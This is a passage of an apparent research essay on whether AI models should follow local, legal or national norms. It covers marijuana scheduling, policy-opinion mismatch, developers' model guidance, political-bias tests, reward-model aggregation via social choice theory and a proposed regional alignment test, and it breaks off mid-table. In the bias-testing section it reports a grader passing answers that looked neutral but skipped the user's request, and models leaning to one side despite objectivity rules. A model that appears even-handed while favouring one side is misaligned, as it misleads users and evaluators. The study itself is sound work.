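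Federal law sorts drugs into schedules, and Schedule I is for those with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved some marijuana to the less restrictive Schedule III.

| Product | Federal status after the April order |
|---|---|
| Marijuana medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Schedule III |
| Medical marijuana sold under a state licence | Schedule III |
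| Recreational marijuana | Schedule I, and illegal even in states that allow it |

The rules kept changing through the autumn. At the end of October, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). A few weeks later, a federal appeals court stopped the agency from enforcing new restrictions on companies seeking this approval (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*). In November, the DEA filed its last brief in a separate, ongoing hearing on whether to move the rest of marijuana to Schedule III (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Massachusetts voters could also have changed state law that month, but they kept recreational marijuana legal (LeMoult and Turken, 2026, *Recreational cannabis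 to stay legal; public records law to expand in Mass*).

A model whose training data ended in March 2026 would get the federal status of medical marijuana wrong unless it searched for the current rules. That month, the Congressional Research Service warned that Schedule III status would not by itself make state medical programmes comply with federal law, because patients would need a valid prescription. The April order also changed that by accepting the certifications that states already used. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026) concluded that patients now appear to be allowed to possess medical marijuana without an ordinary prescription.

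Enforcement makes the advice even harder to give. Federal courts sentenced 383 people for marijuana trafficking in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 3,381 in 2016. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The ban doesn't protect recreational use, but the federal government has largely let states apply their own laws on that too.

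Suppose an adult in Denver asks where to buy recreational marijuana. If the assistant followed federal law, it would refuse to name a shop that Colorado licenses and almost everyone there regards as legal. If it followed only state law, it might name the shop and say nothing else. That would be fine for most people but could harm someone applying for a visa or a federal job, because marijuana use can disqualify them. The assistant should answer the question and briefly mention the federal consequences, adding detail if the user has said something that makes them relevant.

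The evidence on whether assistants state local law correctly is mostly indirect. The States United Democracy Center counted links to official election websites, but an answer can be correct without one. The study of which institutional frameworks chatbots assume was about countries rather than regions within them. O'Keefe and colleagues say that current models can reason about statutes with some reliability and look up changes in the law, which suggests that errors about local law can be fixed but doesn't show how common they are.

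### Questions the law leaves open

Even perfect knowledge of the law would not answer most moral questions. No state requires adults to visit their elderly parents or keep a promise to a friend. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many immoral acts are legal, "often rightfully so", since few people would want the police to enforce good manners.

The mother who asked whether her nine-year-old could walk home alone lived in a fictional state with a fixed minimum age. Utah passed a law in 2018 that sets no minimum age and does not treat it as neglect to let a sufficiently mature child walk to school or play outside unsupervised. An assistant could tell a mother in Utah that the state is unlikely to punish her for letting her son walk, but she probably also wants to know whether he will be safe and what the neighbours will think.

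An assistant that treated the law as a complete guide would have to say that whatever is legal is fine. This is itself a moral view, and few people in any region hold it.

### How often state policy matches majority opinion

A tester can't use laws as a substitute for surveys, because laws don't reliably reflect what residents want. In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support in every state for 39 policies, including policies on abortion, health care and law enforcement. They used multilevel regression and poststratification, the method behind many of the state and county estimates above. They found that states had the policy most of their residents wanted only about half the time.

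*Democratic deficit on salient issues* used newer data to confirm the mismatch Lax and Phillips found between policy and opinion. It also takes up their result that policy matches opinion more often on issues that get more public attention. Matsusaka (2025) likewise reports that policy matches opinion about half the time in direct comparisons, and found that individual legislators voted with the majority 66% of the time.

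Lax and Phillips found that policy responds strongly to opinion, even though it matches what the majority wants only half the time, as often as a coin toss would. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that support for a policy in ten states is 40, 45, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 68, 72 and 76%, and that a state adopts it only if support is above two thirds. The three states with the most support adopt it, so in one sense policy follows opinion perfectly. But only those three and the two states where most people oppose the policy have what their majority wants. In the other five, a majority wants the policy and doesn't have it.

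The figure of one half comes from polls, which mostly cover policies that people argue over, so it does not apply to the law as a whole. The match would have been much better if the 39 policies had included laws against robbery and arson. The low figure is still the relevant one for a regional test, which also concentrates on disputed questions.

Whether a law matches opinion can also depend on the survey question. Arkansas's ban allows abortion only to save the woman's life. Pew found that 41% of residents wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, so the ban fits the majority view. But in PRRI's survey, only 21% wanted it illegal in all cases. Some of those who chose "illegal in most cases" may be content with the ban, while others probably wanted an exception for rape. A yes/no comparison would count Arkansas as a match without showing this difference.

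The law sometimes departs from local opinion on purpose. Same-sex couples can marry even in Mississippi because the Supreme Court decided that the right should not depend on a state's majority. O'Keefe and colleagues consider such protections part of what makes law legitimate. An assistant that explains to a gay couple in Mississippi how to get a marriage licence is following the law, so it would be strange to mark it down for going against the opinion of about half the state.

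### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The law leaves so much open that developers have to decide what an assistant does in the remaining cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers (here, businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and users. OpenAI does not want a model to decide for itself which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

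Some rules are defaults that a user can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among these user-level rules. A user could therefore ask for an argument from the standpoint of her church, and a school district in Alabama could build a tutor that follows the state's curriculum standards. OpenAI thus leaves much of the choice between local and national norms to whoever is giving the instructions, and the default applies when they don't specify.

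Users cannot change the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, but what counts as illicit is not obvious in a federation. Colorado lets adults grow a few cannabis plants at home, but growing even one can carry up to five years in prison under federal law. If someone in Colorado asks why the leaves on his plants are turning yellow, the assistant has to choose between state and federal law before it can apply the rule. Under the October 2025 rule on moral questions, laws and social norms are relevant context, which would favour helping him. But the assistant would know he lives in Colorado only if he said so or it asked.

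Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its January 2026 constitution, it compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as one example. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some users won't like it.

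Anthropic treats the rule of law as one of many values that Claude should weigh. It also wants conscience to be a backstop in case the law permits something terrible, as it is for human professionals. This approach handles the Montgomery bus example better than strict obedience to the law would. But it also makes Anthropic's idea of conscience matter more, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to take priority because a developer's values come from so few people.

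As one would expect, neither company's document sets out the laws of each state. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, often to provide details Claude wouldn't otherwise know. Anthropic says these should never conflict with the constitution. Such guidelines could specify when a model should ask which state a user is in, for example before answering a question about abortion or tenancy.

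Written rules are also weaker evidence than behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5's answers usually contained arguments only for the left-leaning side, even though OpenAI's rules make objectivity the default.

### Testing political even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether models treat opposing political views alike. It uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay defending each party's health policy. A version of Claude judges whether the two answers are equally good. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports scores for three models that are now out of date: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

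Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. By that standard, a model could write a full essay for one side and only a polite paragraph about the other side's request, and still count as even-handed.

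High scores on this test are compatible with the Post's finding that chatbots lean left, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides when asked and still favour one side when answering an open question. The ability to write for both sides matters most to people who already know what they think, while favouring one side in open answers affects those who are still deciding.

The larger problem for a regional test is that the two sides are national. Pairing a prompt for the left with one for the right will not show whether a model deals fairly with a county's dispute over Sunday hunting, which may split both parties. It also misses people who hold neither side's usual combination of views, such as Utahns who oppose legal abortion but support laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination.

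### The executive order on ideological neutrality

The US government has made neutrality a condition of some sales. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
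- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Under the exception in the second principle, a company can meet the requirement for openness by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or specifications, so the order partly regulates hidden slants rather than slants in general. The order also covers only what agencies buy, so it doesn't govern how OpenAI's ChatGPT answers a teenager in Ohio. But a company that sells one model to everyone has a reason to make the whole model acceptable to the government.

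In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. This approach relies mainly on basic documents that agencies must obtain about a model and on complaints from users, who must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. Complaints would show what users find biased, but a user in Vermont and one in Arkansas might report opposite faults in the same answer.

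Companies had already begun to advertise their neutrality. Fortune (2025) connected the publication of Anthropic's test with the administration's campaign against "woke AI", though Anthropic presented the test as part of continuing work. The Decoder pointed to training that rewards answers about respecting traditional values and institutions, and concluded that Anthropic was bringing Claude into line with the politics of the moment. Anthropic may have been both continuing its earlier work and responding to political pressure. The training might also correct an existing lean to the left, so its timing alone doesn't show that it made Claude less neutral.

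The order's examples show how hard it is to define neutrality for a whole country. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it objects to. But in Pew's 2018 survey, most urban residents said that white people benefit from advantages Black people do not have, while most rural residents did not. A model that presented that view as one side's opinion would seem fair to many rural residents but evasive to many urban ones. Part of the question is also factual, so the truth-seeking principle could require a plainer answer than the neutrality principle seems to allow.

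### Does neutrality depend on the region?

Developers who want a model to stay neutral on contested questions need a way to decide which questions are contested. Suppose a developer counts a question as settled if at least 70% of people are on one side. Applying this threshold to PRRI's 2025 figures gives different results for the country and for individual states.

| View | United States | Least supportive state | Most supportive state |
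|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 61%, contested | Utah, 36%, contested | Vermont, 78%, settled |
| Same-sex couples should be able to marry | 65%, contested | Mississippi, 47%, contested | Massachusetts, 85%, settled |
| Laws should protect LGBTQ people from discrimination | 72%, settled | Arkansas, 53%, contested | Massachusetts, 85%, settled |

If the model used national figures, it would give people in Massachusetts both sides of a question that 85% of them agree on, and people in Arkansas one side of a question that divides them almost evenly. The results also depend on the threshold. At 60%, all three questions would be settled nationally, and Utah might count as settled against legal abortion.

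Using each state's own figures would fix these errors but create a worse problem. In Mississippi in 1850, hardly any voters opposed slavery, so a model that took its list of contested questions from them would have treated slavery as plainly acceptable. More than half of the state's people were enslaved and had no vote. Such figures depend on who is counted, and local majorities have often decided that.

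Under Anthropic's criterion, a question is contested if reasonable, informed people disagree about it, regardless of how many people take each side. This could give the same list of contested questions in every state, since the merits of an argument don't depend on where it is made. But someone still has to judge who is reasonable. If the judges are mostly young graduates, as OpenAI's early raters were, they may consider a question settled that a churchgoer in Arkansas considers open.

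One workable compromise is for a developer to use the same list everywhere to decide when the model withholds a verdict, but let the model describe opinion differently in each place. A user in Massachusetts who asked about same-sex marriage would be told that the country is divided and that most people in her state support it. She might be annoyed that the assistant won't agree with her, as might a user in Mississippi who opposes it, but neither would get a different moral verdict because of where they live.

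## What happens when a whole country's preferences are combined?

Combining a country's preferences usually produces one answer for everybody. That answer depends on the voting rule and on who gives the feedback. The standard way of training assistants on human feedback works roughly like a Borda count, a rule that favours answers most people find acceptable. But if most of the people giving feedback come from one region, that region's favourite can win instead.

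### The case for one national standard

Under a national standard, a farmer in Wyoming counts as much as a lawyer in Boston. Voting theorists call this anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two people swap their votes. Everyone also gets the same assistant, so it doesn't need to know where users live and can't stereotype them by region.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that feedback from a wide range of people makes a system fairer, less likely to miss something important and easier for the public to accept. They add that a body such as the US federal government may want a single system for all citizens. Stray, Yang and colleagues think one source of information that everyone trusts is better than several that opposing groups trust separately (*Political Neutrality as Balanced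 Approval*, 2026).

Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't require giving everyone the same answer, though. A developer could count everyone equally within each region and give the regions different answers, which can please more people, as McConnell's betting example showed. Someone also has to choose a rule for turning conflicting preferences into one answer, because equal votes don't determine that rule.

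### How a reward model combines preferences

Developers often adopt a rule without choosing it explicitly. They do so when they turn annotators' choices between pairs of responses into a reward model, which gives every response a score *r*. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, predicts how often annotators will prefer response *a* to response *b*:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

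If 75% of annotators prefer *a*, the odds are three to one, so the formula fits when the score of *a* is about 1.1 higher than the other response's score, because *e*^1.1 is about 3. With many responses, training adjusts all the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula doesn't represent who is choosing. The 75% could mean that three quarters of the country firmly prefers *a* and the rest firmly prefers *b*, or that everybody slightly prefers *a* and sometimes picks *b* by mistake. The scores would be the same in both cases. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the reward model describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices.

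### Why the result resembles a Borda count

In a Borda count, people rank the options, and an option earns one point for every option below it on each person's list. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model puts responses in the same order as a Borda count when it can't see the differences between annotators, such as where they live. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of choices that favour *a* over *b*, and there are *m* responses, the Borda score of *a* is its average share:

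$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

At the best fit, changing any single score would make the predictions worse, which is true only if each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so its actual win rate must be higher too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation behind this proof to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

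The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues depends on three conditions:

- The developer has unlimited comparisons.
- Every pair of responses is equally likely to come up.
- The model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives to others.

Real training only approximates these conditions. A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so its scores depend on each other. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied simple linear reward models, and Halpern and colleagues explain that these can score one response higher even when every annotator prefers the other. The same failure occurs in some more complex models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a way of fitting linear models that makes it less common.

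### Three regions and three answers

Imagine a country with three regions, whose residents rank three possible answers to a moral question.

| Region | Share of population | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 45% | X, Y, Z |
| Plains | 35% | Z, Y, X |
| Mountains | 20% | Y, Z, X |

A first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. For every 100 people, X gets 2 × 45 = 90 points, Y gets 45 + 35 + 2 × 20 = 120, and Z gets 2 × 35 + 20 = 90. Y wins, even though it has the fewest first choices, because nobody ranks it last.

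Other rules applied to the same rankings give different results.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | X, with 45% |
| Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes | Z, by 55% to 45% over X |
| Borda count | Y, with 120 points |
| Most head-to-head majorities | Y, preferred to X by 55% and to Z by 65% |
| Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and uses their first choice | X 45% of the time, Z 35% and Y 20% |

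A reward model fitted to these preferences would score Y about 0.4 above both X and Z. It would rate X and Z as equally good, although 55% of people prefer Z to X. The scores would also not show that people on the coast and people on the plains want opposite things.

Y may be a sensible compromise if, for example, X is "always wrong", Y is "it depends" and Z is "always fine". But only one person in five ranks Y first. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

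A higher score also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will usually give Y, because developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Suppose the model begins by answering X 60% of the time and Y and Z 20% each. A light adjustment might multiply the odds of Y against each of the others by 1.5. The model would then still answer X 55% of the time and Y only 27%. With an adjustment five times as strong, it would answer Y 65% of the time. So if the adjustment is light, the internet text that shaped the model's first answers can outweigh the annotators' preferences.

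### When most annotators come from one region

Now suppose that 80% of the annotators live on the coast, 12% on the plains and 8% in the mountains. X gets 160 points, Y gets 108 and Z gets 32, so X wins even though nobody has changed their mind. If the plains and the mountains keep their relative sizes, X wins whenever the coast supplies more than about 58% of the annotators.

If developers know where each annotator lives, they can correct this with poststratification. Each coastal annotator would count for 45/80, or about 0.56 of a vote, each annotator from the plains for 2.9 votes and each from the mountains for 2.5. This restores the original scores, and Y wins again. The result is less precise, however, because a few annotators now account for much of the total weight. A thousand annotators would give roughly the same precision as 560 recruited in the right proportions. As with the YourMorals.org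 volunteers, the correction fails if people who do paid online tasks think differently from their neighbours.

Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services that researchers have used to find annotators. They suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which try to make a small group resemble the whole population. Instructions also matter, since developers often ask annotators to apply a set of criteria instead of their own views. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by contrast, 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own preferences and values, though they too came through a commercial labelling platform.

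Some evidence suggests that the choice of annotators changes the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven small models on different groups' ratings. Conservatives rated the responses about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved by five percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings. These results suggest that an unbalanced mix of regions could also matter, but the study compared political, gender and ethnic groups, so it doesn't measure how much.

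In the same study, how developers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. People who rated the same response differed about 85% of the time, and training on every rating reduced toxic responses about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, taking a majority vote before training also makes the reward model rank responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win instead of by Borda score. In the three-region country, this would move Z ahead of X.

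### Counting people or counting regions

A developer could give each region one vote instead, much as the US Senate gives each state two seats. In the example, Y would get 4 points, Z 3 and X 2. Y would still win, but X would fall from a tie for second place to last because the coast would lose its advantage in numbers.

This protects small regions from being outvoted, but it gives up anonymity. If every American state had the same weight, a person in Wyoming would count more than 60 times as much as a person in California. The result would also depend on the regional boundaries. If the government divided the coast into four regions that all ranked the answers X-Y-Z, X would win with 8 points to 7 for Y, though no one's opinion had changed.

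Counting people avoids both problems and is easier to defend when an assistant gives everyone the same answer. Developers can still check how well the result fits each region, since a good national average can hide regional errors.

### Strength of preference

Counting people equally ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that, among 100 users, reading about the grants lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 and raises it by 50 points for the other 20. Mentioning the grants would then lose 80 points and gain 1,000. But the reward model is trained only on which answer users prefer, and they prefer to leave the grants out by 80 to 20. In the same way, an assistant could leave out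 a warning about well water that a rural minority needs.

More annotators wouldn't solve this, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how much someone prefers one of them. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained model achieves, in the worst case. They assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. If β describes how consistent they are, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

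$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When β is 5, someone who gets full satisfaction from one response and none from another picks the first 99% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so even the method with the best worst case could deliver only 40% of the possible satisfaction. That method is Nash learning, which uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. For standard training, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. These limits are for the least favourable populations, and most losses would be smaller.

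Asking people for more information helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which types of people make up the population and what each type wants. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. But if strong preferences are given more weight, a small group of fanatics could override everybody else.

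Even if developers knew exactly how satisfied everyone would be, they would have to decide how to combine the figures. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas for this:

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *u* is each person's satisfaction and *n* is the number of people. When α is 0, the formula is an ordinary average, and a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied. When α is 1, it is the geometric mean. Suppose one answer gives 0.9 to the 80% of people who live in cities and 0.2 to everyone else, while another gives 0.7 to all. The first answer has the higher ordinary average, 0.76 to 0.70, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.70 to 0.67.

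### Choosing the rule deliberately

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, shows that no rule is ideal. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, applies to choices among three or more options. Suppose a rule works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that such a rule must make one person a dictator.

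The Borda count does not meet the last of these conditions, which matters when a language model writes the candidate answers. Suppose the model produces Z in two nearly identical wordings, and everyone slightly prefers the first. The four options are now worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and Z wins because its first wording gets 190 points and Y gets 185. If a model generates many versions of one region's view and few of another's, it could affect the result even if the annotators are unbiased. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

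Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Twelve prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so for each option, a majority prefers another. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. A cycle among unpopular answers would not matter much, but if it includes the leading answers, Nash learning mixes them.

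Annotators may also misreport their views to influence the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what that person wants. The median would be 6 either way. Misreporting can backfire under other rules, such as the Borda count. If everyone on the coast ranked Y last to help X, the winner would be Z, the answer they like least.

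Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before any reward model is trained on them. In another, a model learns to predict individual ratings from people's traits, and the developer averages its predictions over a simulated population with a representative mix of traits. This resembles multilevel regression and poststratification, and would have the same weakness in places where residents' preferences differ from those of people with the same traits elsewhere. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that developers can also change the rule by changing the formula they use to fit the reward model.

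### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Developers can try to preserve the disagreement instead of looking for a single winner. Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of pluralistic alignment. In the first, Overton pluralism, the assistant presents every reasonable answer. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. If asked the question from the three-region country, the assistant would explain X, Y and Z.

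The definition does not specify which population to use. In PRRI's survey, 8% of Americans but 21% of people in Arkansas wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases. If a view needed 10% support to be included, an assistant that used national figures would omit this one, even though a fifth of Arkansans hold it. An assistant that used state figures would include it in Arkansas and omit it in Nevada, where only 2% hold it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies Overton pluralism for particular groups as an opportunity for further research.

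People seem to like balanced answers more than one might expect. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control. The balanced responses gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than for responses that took the rater's own side. The default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals, but Grok's did not.

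The experiment divided people by their position on each issue, so researchers could use the same method on a local dispute that doesn't follow party lines. The participants came from Prolific and read one response per issue, so the results don't show whether people would keep using an assistant that never agreed with them. Approval is also a poor guide when one side is wrong about the facts, so Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values.

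Two equal paragraphs can also give a false impression of local opinion. A reader in Vermont might conclude that the state is evenly split on abortion when 78% want it to be legal in all or most cases. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would fix this if the assistant knew the figures.

Covering more views and appearing neutral are different goals. In a study with 1,208 participants, Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured what share of the reasonable perspectives each response included. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that this score had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that longer responses are harder to read. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single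 small model trained to present several views, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarize their outputs.

### Adapting to a chosen view

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective it is given. A user on the plains could ask for the case for Z, and a user who had moved there from the coast could ask for the case for X. This suits people who know what they want, such as someone preparing a sermon or a debate speech. It works less well if the assistant chooses the perspective based on the user's location, because that can lead to stereotyping.

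*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for giving different groups different answers using only one comparison per person. The method learns a single model that uses the user's group memberships, and it limits the loss of satisfaction for every group at once. Groups can overlap, so a user could belong to both a region and a church. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group could have been 28% more satisfied with its own best choice than with the result of Nash learning. With the new method, the gap was 8%.

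Coffee is an easy case because nobody minds what others drink. The method also needs enough people from the smallest group. A developer who recruited Americans at random would need about 280,000 annotators to get 500 from Wyoming. Recruiting extra people in Wyoming would be cheaper, but the developer would then have to give their answers less weight when calculating any national figure.

A steered model can also give the right answer without following the reasoning behind it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of different organizations. In one area, models made similarly accurate decisions, although some followed the organization's reasoning much more closely than others. An assistant might give the answer most people on the plains prefer while misunderstanding why they prefer it, and then answer the next question incorrectly. Even accurate steering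 has drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues note that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think.

### Matching the population's distribution

A distributional model would match the three-region country by answering X 45% of the time, Z 35% and Y 20%, the same result as a random dictatorship. This is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice. Nearly half the time, someone on the plains would get X, the answer almost everyone around her likes least. If the model matched each region separately, it would always give her Z, but it would need her location.

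Training on human feedback tends to push models toward the majority's answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a population that splits 51 to 49 between two answers. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, both standard training and Nash learning produce a model that always gives the majority's answer. If two people in a hundred changed sides, the model would always give the other answer.

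Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after such training, using survey questions and a measure of distance on which 0 is a perfect match. For the American public, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2. It rose in nearly every other comparison too.

Few researchers have tried to train models to match a population, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One system uses a separate model for each community and weights each model's answers by its community's share of the population, such as the share who are Democrats or Republicans. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

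Pairwise comparisons may not contain the information that a distributional model needs. In a second hypothetical country, 20% of people rank the answers X-Y-Z, 25% Y-X-Z, 20% Y-Z-X, 25% Z-X-Y and 10% Z-Y-X. Every head-to-head result is the same as in the three-region country, with Y preferred to X by 55% and to Z by 65%, and Z preferred to X by 55%. But X is the first choice of 20% of people here, compared with 45% in the three-region country. No method that uses only the head-to-head percentages can match the first choices in both countries. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which populations could have produced the comparisons and aim for answers roughly proportional to them. A developer could also ask annotators for their first choice, as an ordinary opinion survey does.

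## How should a regional test of alignment be built?

A regional test should use questions on which local opinion, the law and national opinion disagree, and should vary only what the model knows about the user. If the answers move towards one of the three by more than the survey error, that is evidence that the model follows it. None of the studies described so far does all of this. The design below is a new, untested proposal that combines parts of several of them.

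It has seven steps:

1. Choose the regions, and find surveys with enough respondents in each.
2. Choose questions on which the regions clearly differ, plus some on which they agree.
3. Record the local majority, the law and the national majority for each question and region.
4. Check whether people in each region share a norm.
5. Write prompts that differ only in what they reveal about the user.
6. Put each prompt to the model many times, both as a multiple-choice question and as an ordinary request.
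7. Score the answers against all three targets, and measure how well the model captures the differences between regions.

Testers should write down the questions and scoring rules before they see any answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever score gives the most striking result.

### How large a difference has to be

Two regions may seem to differ only because of who happened to answer the survey. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people answers yes, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

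$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 400 people respond in each state and opinion is evenly split, the standard error of each state's percentage is 2.5 points. The errors in the two states combine, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. A seven-point gap is about two standard errors, and two states with identical opinions would show a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

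Real surveys are less precise, because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others'. PRRI's *Abortion Views in All 50 States* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.7, meaning the sampling variance is 1.7 times that of a simple random sample. With that design effect, 400 respondents give the precision of about 235, and the gap has to be nine points instead of seven. Pew Research Center (2025) lists margins of error for its 2023–24 survey of 6.2 points for Kentucky, with 428 respondents, and 6.8 points for Connecticut, with 372, so those two states would also have to differ by about nine points.

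Comparing every pair of states makes false findings likely. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and if all the states were identical, about 61 pairs would still pass the test by chance. It is safer to begin with the spread across all the states and subtract the part that sampling error would produce:

$$\text{true variance}\approx\text{observed variance}-\text{average sampling variance}$$

If the state figures on a question have a standard deviation of 4 points and each has a standard error of 3.3, the standard deviation of true state opinion is only about 2.3 points, too little for a useful test. On legal abortion, the standard deviation of PRRI's state figures is about ten points, so most of the spread reflects real differences between states.

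Testers should use one survey to choose the questions and another to score the model. A question that shows large regional gaps in the first survey probably does so partly by chance, so its gaps will tend to be smaller in the second.

The test also needs questions on which regions agree, because a model can invent differences. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reports experiments in which models answered as men and as women on topics where the researchers expected no disagreement. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and a model called Titan gave the two groups significantly different opinions. These models are old, but a newer one might do the same with Ohio and Vermont. One possible question is whether the government should cut social programmes to lower taxes. The American Communities Project's 15 types of community differed little on this.

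### Questions that separate the three targets

On a yes/no question, at least two of the three targets must agree, which leaves four patterns. In the table, "yes" means that most people support legal abortion or same-sex marriage, or that the law allows it.

| Pattern | Example | Local majority | Law | National majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Abortion in Vermont | Yes | Yes | Yes |
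| Law differs | Abortion in Texas | Yes | No | Yes |
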